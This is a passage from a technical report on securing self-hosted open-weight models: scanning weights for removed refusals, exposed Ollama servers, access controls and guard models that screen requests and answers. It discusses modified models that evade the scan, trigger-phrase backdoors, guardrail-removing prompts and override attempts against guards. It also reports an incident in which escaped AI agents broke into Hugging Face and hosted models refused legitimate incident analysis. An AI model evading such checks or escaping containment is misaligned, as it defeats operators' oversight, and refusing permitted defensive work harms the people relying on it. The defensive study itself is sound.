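Messenger had chosen the thresholds using these same 14 models. For a fairer test, he left out one model at a time, set new thresholds from the other 13 and classified the one left out. AMS got 10 of 14 right, or 71%. Separation correlated with compliance at −0.546, so models with higher separation tended to comply less. Separation accounts for about 30% of the variation in compliance. With so few models, the correlation is barely statistically significant, and a rank correlation was not significant.

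Two of the four errors are arguably errors in the labels. Mistral's model was supposed to pass because it is an ordinary instruction-tuned model, but it complied with nearly everything, so the alarm was justified. Nobody had tampered with it, so a low score is a sign of weak refusals, whatever the cause. The first modified copy of Llama was labeled "warning", but AMS rated it critical.

The check's real failures are the modified Gemma and the second modified copy of Llama, which both passed. Messenger reports that a comparison with the original catches the modified Gemma, but his own figures make this doubtful. At the layer where the original's groups are furthest apart, the similarity was 0.83 and the separations differed by about 15%, both within the limits. The similarity fell as low as 0.70 in other layers, so the result depends on which layers the operator checks.

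AMS cannot detect the second modified copy of Llama, because fine-tuning changed the copy's answers but left both the separation and the direction largely intact. Messenger treats such changes as the main limit of his method and expects that detecting them will require looking at later stages of the model's computation or testing its answers.

AMS can also raise false alarms, because the score depends heavily on which 16 pairs it uses. Messenger recommends judging each model by the lower end of its score's 95% confidence interval. Only two of the seven instruction-tuned models would pass by that standard. The scan takes 10 to 40 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, and he advises operators to use it as a first check, followed by tests of the model's behaviour.

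### Testing the quantised copy

Messenger also measured how quantisation alone affects the score. At four bits, the separation for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 5.67 to 5.42, a change of 4.4%. The small drop is mildly reassuring, but the score does not measure refusals. The second modified copy of Llama scored 5.45 and complied with almost everything, so a score of 5.42 does not show that the quantised model still refuses what the original refused.

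The department can check whether its four-bit copy refuses less often than the full-precision original by sending both the same 100 harmful prompts. It could rent the original from a hosting company for an hour. With 100 prompts, a drop from 90 refusals to 80 is about the smallest that would be unlikely to occur by chance. Confirming a drop from 90% to 87% would take closer to a thousand prompts.

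The whole check could look like this:

| Step | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|
| Update llama.cpp or Ollama before opening the file | Whether the software has flaws that nobody has found |
| Compare the file's SHA-256 hash with the publisher's, or convert the original weights | Whether the publisher is honest; what conversion did to the model |
| Read the file's licence and parent model, then look up the developer's own licence and card | Whether the fields are true |
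| Compare the chat template with the developer's; in Ollama, also read the Modelfile | Whether a harmless-looking difference has a hidden purpose |
| Scan the weights with AMS, and compare them with a trusted copy | Whether someone changed the model's answers without changing the score |
| Send the 100 prompts to the exact file that will run | How the model responds to requests unlike those prompts |

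The scan needs a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory for a model of this size. A department without one can skip the scan, since the prompts test refusals more directly. AMS loads models with Hugging Face's software, not llama.cpp, so it is simplest to scan the weights before converting them. No step reliably finds a change in the weights that only a secret phrase activates, because the model behaves normally until someone types the phrase.

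A small firm that installs a model with one command will do none of this. Ollama could do some of it for the firm, for example by comparing the template with the developer's and showing the licence before the first conversation.

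## Ollama servers left open to the internet

Once the small firm has a model running on its rented server, its staff will want to use it from their own computers. By default they can't, because Ollama listens at 127.0.0.1, an address every computer reserves for itself, so only programs on the same machine can connect. *Expose Ollama on the Network* (2026), a tutorial from the hosting company centron, explains the usual remedy, which is to change the OLLAMA_HOST setting. If the operator sets it to 0.0.0.0, Ollama accepts connections from every network the machine is attached to. That may mean only the office network for an office computer behind a router, but it means the whole internet for a rented server with a public address and no firewall.

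Ollama doesn't require a password, so anyone who can reach the server can use its models, delete them, add others or create a version with a different system prompt. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (2026), the blogger insecurestack reports deleting a model from a test machine without credentials. A stranger can also copy a model that a firm has fine-tuned on its customer correspondence, according to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026).

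Users have asked for built-in authentication since October 2023. LeakIX, which runs a search engine for exposed systems, says a contributor submitted working code for a password check in 2024. Morgan, Ollama's chief executive, turned it down and recommended a *reverse proxy*, a separate program that receives every request first and can demand a login. He reasoned that operators use many different login systems, and a proxy can work with any of them. A proxy suits the university, which has a login system and staff to connect it, but the small firm probably has neither.

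LeakIX calls the refusal negligent and points to older software that made the same choice. The database MongoDB changed its defaults after attackers wiped more than 27,000 open databases in January 2017 and demanded ransoms. Redis, another database, has refused outside connections since 2016 unless the operator explicitly allows them. LeakIX wants Ollama to add a setting for a key, but an optional key would do little for an operator who changes one setting and does nothing else. Redis's approach would help more because it blocks strangers until the operator decides whether to let them in.

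### Counting the open servers

The largest study is SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026 with the scanning company Censys. The researchers scanned the internet for 293 days and recorded 175,108 different hosts running Ollama in 130 countries. Far fewer were online at once. The scans produced 7.23 million observations, so they recorded at most about 24,700 hosts on an average day. Of all the hosts, 36% appeared only once, while about 23,000 (13%) appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of the observations. Home internet addresses can change, so some machines may have counted as several hosts.

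Other counts of exposed servers vary widely. In September 2025, Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* reported 1,139 and Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reported 10,600. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) reported 300,000 the following May.

| Count | Source | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,139 | Cisco, September 2025 | Servers on Ollama's default port that were listed in Shodan, a search engine for connected devices |
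| 10,600 | Censys, September 2025 | One day's view of all ports, minus likely decoys |
| 175,108 | SentinelLABS, January 2026 | Every host seen during 293 days |
| 12,269 | LeakIX, February 2026 | Servers without authentication found by its own scanner |
| Over 25,000 | insecurestack, April 2026 | Everything that Shodan labelled as Ollama |
| About 300,000 | Cyera, May 2026 | No method given |

The Censys figures suggest that better indexing by Shodan could explain most of the 22-fold rise from Cisco's count to the April count. The blogger behind the April count concluded that it could not explain a rise that large. But in the same month that Cisco found 1,139 servers, Censys found 21,100 before removing decoys, and the April count is only about a fifth higher than that. Cisco also looked only at the default port, and Censys found over a quarter of the servers on other ports.

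Censys excluded half of the 21,100 hosts it found because they looked like *honeypots*, decoys that security researchers set up to study attackers. Over half of the 21,100 were in one Amazon network, where most hosts offered 49 or more services, while no host at the German company Hetzner offered more than 26. Censys therefore excluded every host with more than 45 services.

Cyera's figure is twelve times the April count, and nobody can check it because its method is unknown. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) repeated it two days later. Based on the counts with a known method, between 10,000 and 25,000 servers were probably open on a typical day.

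### What scans show about use

Many open servers don't answer questions. Cisco sent each server a simple arithmetic question, and 214 of the 1,139 (19%) had a working model that responded. About 1,500 of the 10,600 servers in Censys's study (14%) answered at least one of two questions. Among 254 servers in the European Union, insecurestack found that 8% to 12% had a model loaded in memory at any time of day. By default, Ollama unloads a model after five minutes, so a loaded model usually means someone has just used it. A server with nothing loaded may still answer the next request.

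A scan can reveal a server's address, software version and installed models, but not who is sending requests or why. An outsider cannot tell a student's side project from a service that handles a bank's customer data. The models' answers to questions sometimes hint at how they are used. When Censys asked models their purpose, a number replied that it was to help with mental health. People may be confiding in those models without knowing that anyone on the internet can use the same server.

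SentinelLABS reports that 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model request actions such as running a program or opening a file. The researchers consider tool calling without authentication the most severe risk they found. But a host advertises tool calling when an installed model supports it, whether or not a separate program is connected to provide the tools and carry out the requests. The share of servers on which a stranger could trigger real actions is probably well below 48%.

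At least 201 hosts, or about one in 870, used a standard system prompt that removes the model's guardrails. But the researchers could count only the prompts that servers displayed, and they would have missed models whose makers had altered the weights to remove refusals.

These studies mostly measure the opportunity for misuse. SentinelLABS warns that criminals could use the servers to write spam and phishing messages while the owners pay for the electricity. Many websites also trust traffic from home connections, so an attacker could hide behind a household's address. There is some evidence that criminals have already targeted exposed models, as SecurityWeek describes an operation that did so at scale for profit.

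The thief who wants the router exploit could use the small firm's open server. If he instead runs his own model and keeps Ollama's default address, these scans will not find it. The scans therefore find careless operators but miss people who intend misuse and take basic precautions.

### Many operators and a few models

The hosts in the SentinelLABS study were spread over 4,032 separately run networks, but most of them ran similar models. Llama models were the most common, followed by Qwen2 and Gemma2, whether the researchers counted observations, hosts or days online, and 48% of hosts had a model in the same four-bit format, Q4_K_M. SentinelLABS calls this a *governance inversion*, in which responsibility is scattered among thousands of operators who all depend on what a few developers release.

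This gives developers some influence before they publish a model. If Meta improves the refusals in its next small Llama model, thousands of operators may install the improved version.

Software defaults probably explain part of the uniformity. The llama.cpp server downloads the Q4_K_M version of a model from Hugging Face unless the operator chooses another, according to Debian's manual for it, *llama-server*.

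SentinelLABS worried that a flaw in one popular model format could affect a large share of the exposed hosts at once. The flaw that became public four months later was in Ollama itself, which every host in the study ran.

### A flaw fixed in February and disclosed in May

The flaw, CVE-2026-7482, was in the code that processes model files. Anyone who could reach an unpatched server could read parts of its memory without a password. According to Cyera, which discovered the flaw, that memory could contain system prompts, other users' conversations, and settings that often include keys to other services. If programmers had connected a coding assistant to the server, the memory could also contain their files. The flaw's severity score was 9.1 out of 10.

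Ollama released the fix on 25 February 2026 in version 0.17.1, but the release notes did not mark it as a security update (NewMaxx, 2026, *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*). The flaw received its public catalogue number only on 28 April, and Cyera disclosed it on 5 May. In the 69 days between the release and the disclosure, operators could have protected themselves by updating but had no particular reason to hurry. Not announcing a security fix can sometimes keep attackers from noticing the flaw, but this works poorly for open-source software like Ollama because attackers can study every change to the code.

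When OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o, all its users got the change without doing anything, but Ollama could only offer a new version. On macOS and Windows, Ollama downloads updates automatically, and the user restarts the program to install them. On Linux, the operator has to run the installer again. Most rented servers run Linux, so the servers most exposed to the internet are probably also among the least likely to update automatically.

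In April, researchers disclosed flaws in Ollama's Windows updater that could let an attacker install a malicious program by interfering with an update. On 10 May there was still no published fix, and NewMaxx advised Windows users to turn automatic updates off. Users who did so had to check for new versions themselves, and Ollama had just left a serious flaw out of its release notes.

Some operators take more than a year to update. In February 2026, LeakIX found that roughly 1,000 of the 12,269 servers it found (8%) still ran versions with a different serious flaw that was catalogued in 2024.

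Updating also doesn't undo a leak. NewMaxx knew of no confirmed attacks by 10 May, but an attack would not have crashed the server or caused an error in its log, so operators could not rule one out. Anyone whose server had been open before the update needed to replace every key the software might have held, though this would not protect any users' conversations that had already leaked.

### Who can warn an operator or disconnect a server

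A national response team can publish a warning, as ThaiCERT did on 7 May, but a small firm will hear of it only if somebody there follows security news.

Hosting companies are in a better position because they know their customers and can switch off a rented server. Amazon, Hetzner, OVH and Contabo hosted about a third of the servers that LeakIX found, so they could contact a large share of the operators. The April survey argues that hosting companies should act first because they advertise their machines for running models but say little about the risks. They could scan their own networks and email customers whose servers are exposed, which would be much less drastic than disconnecting them.

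People who run servers at home are harder to reach. By one classification, 56% of the hosts in the SentinelLABS study were on telecom networks, which include home internet providers. By a broader one, 32% were on telecom or residential networks. An internet provider can identify its subscriber, but SentinelLABS notes that such networks often have no means to intervene. Depending on the method, 16% to 19% of hosts could not be classified. A network may have a known owner even if a scan doesn't label it, so SentinelLABS's description of these hosts as effectively anonymous seems too strong.

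The model's developer can do the least. If Meta learned that someone was misusing an open Llama server, it could report the server's address to the hosting company, as anyone else could.

### The defaults in three inference servers

*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, a study from 2025, reports that insecure defaults and misconfigurations are common in open-source software for running models. The three inference servers differ in what they leave open:

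| Default | Ollama | llama.cpp's server | vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can connect | Programs on the same machine | Programs on the same machine | Any network the machine is on |
| API key | None built in | None, but the operator can set several | None, but the operator can set one |
| Encryption | None; a proxy can add it | Off until the operator supplies a certificate | Off until the operator supplies a certificate |
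| Limits | One request at a time per model, with up to 512 waiting | Connections time out after an hour | At most 16,384 answers per request; caps on the size of images and audio |

The default address is the least certain entry for vLLM. A copy of its documentation on Mintlify gives 0.0.0.0, but an older reference page from vLLM itself lists no default host. The university should set the address explicitly and use a firewall. vLLM's *Security* also warns that supporting software can open other connections on all networks that vLLM does not control.

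The limits mainly protect the machine from overload. None of them stops one student from sending harmful requests all night.

vLLM's key also protects less than its name suggests. It covers the usual chat functions, but other functions on the same server can run the model or pause the service without it. vLLM's developers tell operators not to rely on the key alone and recommend a reverse proxy that passes on only approved kinds of request. Even the functions that the key does cover were not always safe. NVD's *CVE-2026-48746*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw that allowed people to bypass the key in versions from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0.

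### Access controls worth setting

An operator can combine several controls, most of which work with all three servers:

| Control | What it stops | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the server on 127.0.0.1 | Direct connections from other machines | Malicious programs on the same machine |
| Firewall or private network (VPN) | Strangers on the internet | An infected computer inside the network |
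| Proxy with a login for each user | Anonymous use; the operator can also ban one person | Misuse by someone with a valid login |
| Proxy that passes on only chat requests | Outsiders deleting, copying or replacing models | Harmful chat requests |
| Encryption | Eavesdropping on passwords and prompts | Anything a logged-in user does |
| Limits on each user's requests | One person taking over the hardware, or automated bulk use | A few well-chosen requests |
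| Quick updates, guided by vulnerability notices | Attacks on known flaws | Attacks on flaws that have no fix yet |
| Few keys and few privileges for the server program | Much of the damage after a break-in | The break-in itself |

For the small firm, the simplest choice is a private network that only staff devices can join, with a firewall that blocks everyone else. The firm should then try to reach the server from a phone outside the office, because a server set to 127.0.0.1 can still be public. NewMaxx warns about tunnelling services that people set up for a demonstration and forget to remove, and Ollama's documentation includes the commands for two such services. Larger organisations can automate the check with Elastic's *Ollama API Accessed from External Network*, a ready-made alert that looks for outside connections to Ollama every five minutes.

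Cisco also recommends moving the server to an unusual port and hiding the software's name. This may deter someone who searches only the default port, but Censys found thousands of servers on other ports, so the server still needs a login.

The university also has to protect its users from each other. vLLM stores its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when another prompt starts the same way. The second answer then begins sooner, so a student could test a guess about what somebody else had typed by timing the answer. vLLM's documentation cites research in which such guesses were tested almost perfectly with beginnings of only eight tokens. The proxy can prevent this by attaching a different secret value to each user's requests, so that vLLM never shares stored work between users, though this loses some speed.

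However, the student who wants the router exploit has a valid login, and nothing in the table checks what he asks. The university has to screen the text to catch such requests.

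## Screening text with a second model such as gpt-oss-safeguard

The university can screen text with a guard model, the kind of second model that Thinking Machines recommends running alongside Inkling. Students never deal with the guard directly. A proxy, which can be the same program that handles their logins, sends text to the guard and acts on the verdict. If a student asks for the router exploit, the exchange runs like this:

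1. The proxy receives the request and checks the student's login.
2. It sends the request, with any earlier turns of the conversation, to the guard.
3. If the guard classifies the request as a violation, the proxy returns a refusal and the main model never receives it.
4. Otherwise, the proxy passes the request to the main model and collects the answer.
5. It sends the request and the answer together to the guard.
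6. It delivers the answer, or a refusal in its place.

Screening the answer as well as the request matters because an innocent-looking request can produce a harmful answer. The guard model may miss a request for exploit code that is framed as role-play, but working exploit code looks much the same with or without that framing.

Red Hat's *Deploying NeMo Guardrails* describes a guard server that acts as a proxy between the user and the vLLM model. The proxy reaches vLLM through an OpenAI-compatible API. Ollama and llama.cpp's server offer the same kind of API, so a proxy can sit in front of them too. With vLLM, the guard model normally runs on a second server with its own port. Ollama can serve both models if the machine has enough memory.

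The inference server must accept connections only from the proxy, or students could bypass it. On a laptop, people normally run models without going through a proxy. The command `ollama run` connects straight to Ollama, and llama.cpp's command-line program loads a model without any server.

### A policy that the operator writes

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, in two sizes of about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The model takes the operator's policy along with each text, and writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies before it gives a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts it with traditional safety classifiers, which are trained on thousands of labelled examples without the policy behind the labels, and so have to be retrained when the policy changes. Llama Guard and similar models also come with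 categories that their developers fixed in training.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy with four parts. The university's policy on hacking might look like this:

| Part | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Answer 1 if the text violates the policy and 0 if it does not |
| Definitions | An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in a device or program |
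| Criteria | Violation: working exploit code for a real product. Allowed: explaining a flaw, fixing it, or attacking the security course's practice machines |
| Examples | Four to six short requests close to the line, each with the right label |

Early testing suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens, less than a page, work best. OpenAI advises against vague words such as "usually" and suggests sending ambiguous cases to a person. The operator can also have the guard model output the rule it applied and a short reason, which makes a reviewer's work easier. Several policies fit in one prompt, but each additional one slightly reduces accuracy.

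Operators can start from ready-made policies. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) introduced a set for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard.

The hardware may be a bigger obstacle for a small operator. TechInformed, citing the model card, reports that the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. The department's four-bit copy of Llama takes up a little over 4 gigabytes, so the safeguard model would need far more memory than the model it checks.

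### How well guards detect harmful text

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes an internal test in which the guard received several policies at once and scored a point only if it applied all of them correctly:

| Model | Larger version, fully correct | Smaller version, fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 46.3% | 43.6% |
| gpt-oss, the original model | 32.5% | 32.1% |

Safety Reasoner, the guard that OpenAI uses internally, did best with 52.2%, and the general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%. A fairly accurate guard can still score this low. If it judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all five right only 47% of the time. The extra training raised both gpt-oss-safeguard models well above the originals.

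OpenAI also tested the models on two public datasets and reported *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are violations) and recall (the share of violations that the guard flags). Both model sizes scored 82.9% on a moderation set that OpenAI published in 2022 and just under 80% on ToxicChat, a set of users' messages to a chatbot. OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard.

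A newer guard of that kind appeared in November 2026. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, present an open-weight classifier from the company Reflection that scores a text in 14 fixed categories without reading a policy or writing anything. They compared it with seven other open models on 3,195 requests and 4,338 answers. Because some guards flag text more readily than others, they adjusted each one until it flagged at most 5% of the safe items, and then counted how much harmful material it caught:

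| Guard | Source of the policy | Harmful requests caught | Harmful answers caught | Computing per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | Fixed in training | 78.6% | 93.2% | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Operator's prompt | 66.1% | 35.4% | 3.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Operator's prompt | 62.3% | 31.0% | 3.2 |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | Operator's prompt | 40.4% | 65.7% | 2.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Fixed in training | 45.2% | 65.6% | 2.8 |

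gpt-oss-safeguard did badly on answers partly because of the 5% limit. With its normal verdicts, the smaller version flagged 10.1% of the safe answers, and its F1 implies that it caught about 68% of the harmful ones. Reasoning models tend to be almost certain of every verdict, right or wrong, so raising the threshold to remove false alarms also removes many correct ones. On requests about hacking, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard did slightly better than Iris, catching 75 of 93 against 71, though a gap of four could easily be chance.

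Reflection built both the test and the winning guard, Iris. Iris was also trained on Reflection's policy, with more than 160,000 records, while most of its competitors were only given the policy in a prompt. On four public sets of requests with their original labels, Iris's average F1 was 81.6%, slightly below Shieldstral's 81.9%. Iris moved ahead when the researchers removed items whose labels conflicted with Reflection's policy. That step is reasonable, but it again favours the guard trained on that policy.

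On one of those public sets, released by OpenAI in 2022, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard got 72.0% and the larger 61.9% with Reflection's policy, compared with the 82.9% that OpenAI reported with its own. The settings may have differed in other ways, but much of the gap probably comes from the policies. A guard that correctly applies one organisation's rules will look inaccurate if the labels follow another's. The university should therefore label a few hundred of its own requests and test guards on those. Ovalle and colleagues recommend the same for choosing a threshold, and add that many models now score above 95% on several public sets, which makes them hard to tell apart.

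In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, who had no guard model of their own to promote, labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by hand. They then tested how well general-purpose models and a version of Llama Guard applied Bluesky's rules. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, Llama Guard's F1 was 0.14, while the general model it was built from reached 0.44. Giving Llama Guard the full policy did not close the gap. With detailed rules, general models did better and flagged roughly half as many posts as they did with only category names. The study did not include gpt-oss-safeguard, and social media posts with pictures differ from chatbot requests, but it supports the view that an operator with unusual rules should not expect a guard with fixed categories to apply them.

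No guard stops a determined user every time. A student can reword a refused request and try again, or include text meant to mislead the guard. When a user's message tried to override the system instructions, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b kept to them in 51% of OpenAI's test cases and the original gpt-oss-20b in 64%. OpenAI tested the models as chatbots, so the rates may differ when they classify text.

### Why most alarms can be false

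The university also needs to know how many alarms will be real, which depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the guard detects 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests:

| | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 999 | 98,901 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,094 | 98,906 |

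Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged requests are harmful, or about 9%. In general, if *p* is the share of harmful requests, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is:

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Catching more harmful requests hardly raises the share of alarms that are correct. Even if the guard caught all 100 harmful requests, that share would be only 9.1%. If the false-alarm rate instead fell from 1% to 0.1%, the share would rise to 49%.

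This imaginary guard is also better than the real ones in Reflection's test. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model flagged 4.8% of safe requests with its normal verdicts. Judging by its F1 score, it caught about 65% of harmful ones. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, only 1.3% of the requests it flagged would be harmful. Its false alarm rate should be lower on ordinary traffic, because Reflection deliberately included harmless requests from grey areas in the test.

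The effect also appears in Majumdar and colleagues' random sample of real posts. People judged 2.7% of the posts harmful, 27 times the rate in the example. Even so, 45% to 69% of the posts that the four best models flagged were harmless.

Whether this matters depends on what the university does when the guard flags a request. Suppose its five thousand students each send four requests a day. Each day, the guard in the example would correctly block 19 requests and wrongly block about 200. The average student would be wrongly refused about once every 25 days, which is annoying but tolerable if the student can rephrase the question or appeal. Students on the security course would be wrongly refused far more often, because their legitimate work looks most like misuse.

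Human review is harder to sustain. At two minutes each, reviewing 219 alarms a day would take more than seven hours, and about ten in every eleven would be false. The university should not discipline anyone based on one alarm. Reviewers also need the flagged text, so somebody has to store it and control who reads it.

A second, more careful check can reduce the number of false alarms. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out text on sensitive subjects such as biology, and runs Safety Reasoner only on that text. In the example, the slower guard would read the 1,094 flagged requests instead of all 100,000. If it confirmed 90% of the real alarms and 10% of the false ones, about 86 harmful and 100 harmless requests would remain flagged, so 46% of the alarms would be real. This assumes that the two guards make different mistakes, which is optimistic if both tend to flag the same subjects.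 The second guard also cannot catch the five harmful requests that the first one missed.

The first check can use very little compute. Red Hat tried a list of forbidden phrases, which blocked a question about turning off a webcam filter, and then a 200-million-parameter classifier for detecting attempts to override a model's instructions. The classifier took about 90 milliseconds per request on a laptop and classified 12 of 13 sample prompts correctly. *PGuard* (2026) describes a system that first checks text using the main model's own activations and sends only flagged text to a separate reasoning guard.

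Without such a first check, the guard can need more computation than the model it protects. In Reflection's test, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard generated an average of 1,758 tokens per item at its highest setting, including its reasoning and verdict. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, so generating this output alone takes the guard, with its 3.6 billion active parameters, about 12.7 trillion operations. Llama 3.1 8B needs about 7.4 trillion to process a 300-token request and generate a 160-token answer. Even OpenAI, which has more computing power to spare, devoted as much as 16% of its total compute to safety reasoning in some recent launches.

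### Connecting the models with NeMo Guardrails

An operator could write the proxy from scratch, but frameworks already exist. NVIDIA's open-source NeMo Guardrails calls each check a *rail*. A configuration file lists the models and the order of the checks. NVIDIA's *Check Harmful Content with Reasoning Traces* gives an example with four main entries:

- the main model that answers users
- the guard, in this case NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety
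- an input rail that sends each request to the guard
- an output rail that sends each answer to the guard

For a model on the university's own vLLM server, staff add the server's local address, following NVIDIA's instructions for content-safety checks. Nemotron normally uses 24 built-in categories, but the operator can replace them with a policy in ordinary language. Operators therefore no longer always need a different guard to use their own rules instead of fixed categories. One setting turns Nemotron's written reasoning on for debugging or off for speed.

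Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail framework has a ready-made component for gpt-oss-safeguard. According to the component's reference page, *gpt-oss-safeguard*, it passes the operator's policy to the model as the system message and asks for a reply ending in "VIOLATION" or "SAFE".

A NeMo server can hold several configurations, and Red Hat suggests one for each department. Students in the security course could use a configuration that allows exploits for the practice machines, while the configuration for everyone else blocks them. The proxy would have to choose the configuration based on the student's login, since students given the choice would pick the most permissive one.

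### Checking an answer while the model writes it

Chat programs usually *stream* an answer, showing each piece as soon as the model writes it. If the proxy waits to check the whole answer, the student looks at an empty screen, but if it passes each piece on immediately, the student may read the exploit before the guard has checked it.

*SentGuard* (2026) gives formulas for the total time under three arrangements. An answer has *N* tokens in *M* sentence-sized pieces, the model writes *v* tokens a second, and each check takes *D* seconds. In SentGuard's tests, an average answer had 160 tokens in 16 pieces, and a check took 36 milliseconds. The last two columns assume a model that writes 50 tokens a second:

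| Arrangement | Total time | Finished after | First words after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the complete answer once | N/v + D | 3.24 s | 3.24 s |
| Stop after each piece and wait for the check | N/v + MD | 3.78 s | 0.24 s |
| Check each piece while the model writes the next | N/v + (M − 1)Δ + D | 3.24 s | 0.24 s |

Here Δ is the time the model spends waiting for the guard, and equals the larger of D − (N/M)/v and zero. The model takes 200 milliseconds to write ten tokens and the guard takes 36 milliseconds to check them, so Δ is zero. The guard would slow the model down only if the model wrote more than about 280 tokens a second.

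Other guards check every token. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) compares the guard's time per decision with the model's time per token. It reports 9.8 milliseconds per token for Llama 3 8B and 99.2 for the 70B version. A guard that needs 20 milliseconds per decision would keep up with the 70B model but not the 8B.

gpt-oss-safeguard is far too slow for this. If it wrote 100 tokens a second, its reasoning would take almost 18 seconds at the highest setting. At the lowest setting it wrote 146 tokens on average, or about a second and a half, but caught only 40.6% of harmful requests under the 5% limit. Ovalle and colleagues caution that they ran the two settings on different software versions, so the lower effort may not explain the whole drop. It makes more sense to use gpt-oss-safeguard on complete answers, or on pieces that a faster guard has flagged.

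*FreoStream* (2026) points out that a guard judging an unfinished answer also lacks the context of what comes next. For example, the opening lines of an exploit may look like those of any other network program, and a story about a crime may look harmful until the character gets caught.

NeMo Guardrails checks streamed answers in pieces of 200 tokens and includes the last 50 tokens of the previous piece, so that the guard can read a sentence that spans two pieces. But by default, the user receives each piece before the guard checks it, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*. If the guard finds a violation, the stream stops, but the student already has up to 200 tokens of the offending text, which could be a complete short script. The university should set `stream_first` to false so that students receive only text that has passed.

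The operator must also decide what happens when the guard crashes or takes too long. A system *fails open* if it lets unchecked text through and *fails closed* if it blocks that text. NeMo ends the stream when an output check fails to run. But with the default setting, the student has already received the unchecked piece, so the system fails closed only for the rest of the answer. Failing closed also takes the whole service down whenever the guard is down. A university can probably tolerate that, but a hospital might need a second copy of the guard.

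### Who should set the policy

A customer of a hosted model has to accept the provider's filters, even when they block legitimate work. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wanted to use AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. It first tried hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

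Forlini (2026) later reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the hosted models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. Forlini also reported that the attacker was a combination of OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment.

Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, argues that the episode shows why organisations should control the safeguards around their models themselves. It concedes that this is expensive, that graphics processors can take months to obtain, and that few security teams have the specialists to run them. Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, argues in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that the problem is instead providers' lack of a verified route for legitimate incident responders. She thinks a self-hosted model should be a backup, not a substitute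 for providers' safeguards.

Kelley's reading fits the evidence better. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and a verified route would have solved the refusals. But that route would not have kept the stolen credentials inside the company, so Hugging Face would still have had a reason to use a local model. GLM-5.2 was also useful because it refuses so little, which makes it equally useful to an attacker. With a guard that applies a policy the company wrote itself, Hugging Face could let its incident team submit attack logs and still block the same material from other accounts.

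An operator who is free to write the policy may write a bad one. A hasty list of a few forbidden subjects may trigger too many alarms, as Majumdar and colleagues saw with bare category names. A small firm without a safety specialist may be better off with a guard model whose developer has already chosen the categories, or with one of OpenAI's ready-made policies.

An operator can also write a policy that permits everything, or delete the two rails from the NeMo configuration. A thief who runs his own model would leave out the guard model, so the guard is most useful to the university, whose students cannot change the settings.

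The small firm could benefit too. Ollama offers gpt-oss-safeguard for download with a single command, but that command only starts it as another model to chat with. To screen text with it, the firm would still have to write a policy, set up a proxy and route every request through the proxy, unless Ollama or another supplier included these steps in the installation.

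## Reading the model's internal state in vLLM

A guard model has to process every request and answer, although the main model has already processed the same words. The university could instead check the activations that the main model already computes. This takes far less computation and can flag a request before the model has written anything.

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers for each token. In Qwen3-8B, a model about the size of the department's Llama, the list has 4,096 numbers. Every layer adds its results to a running total called the *residual stream*, and most probes read this total at one chosen layer. A *linear probe* multiplies each number by a weight, adds everything up and converts the sum into a probability:

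s = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here z₁ to z_d are the activations. Training the probe sets the weights w₁ to w_d and the constant b. Suppose a model had only three activations, and training produced b = −1 and the weights 2, 1 and 1.5:

| Request | Activations | s | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an exploit for this router | 0.8, −0.5, 1.2 | −1 + 1.6 − 0.5 + 1.8 = 1.9 | 87% |
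| Help me reset this router | −0.2, 0.4, 0.3 | −1 − 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.45 = −0.55 | 37% |

With a threshold of 50%, the probe would flag only the first request.

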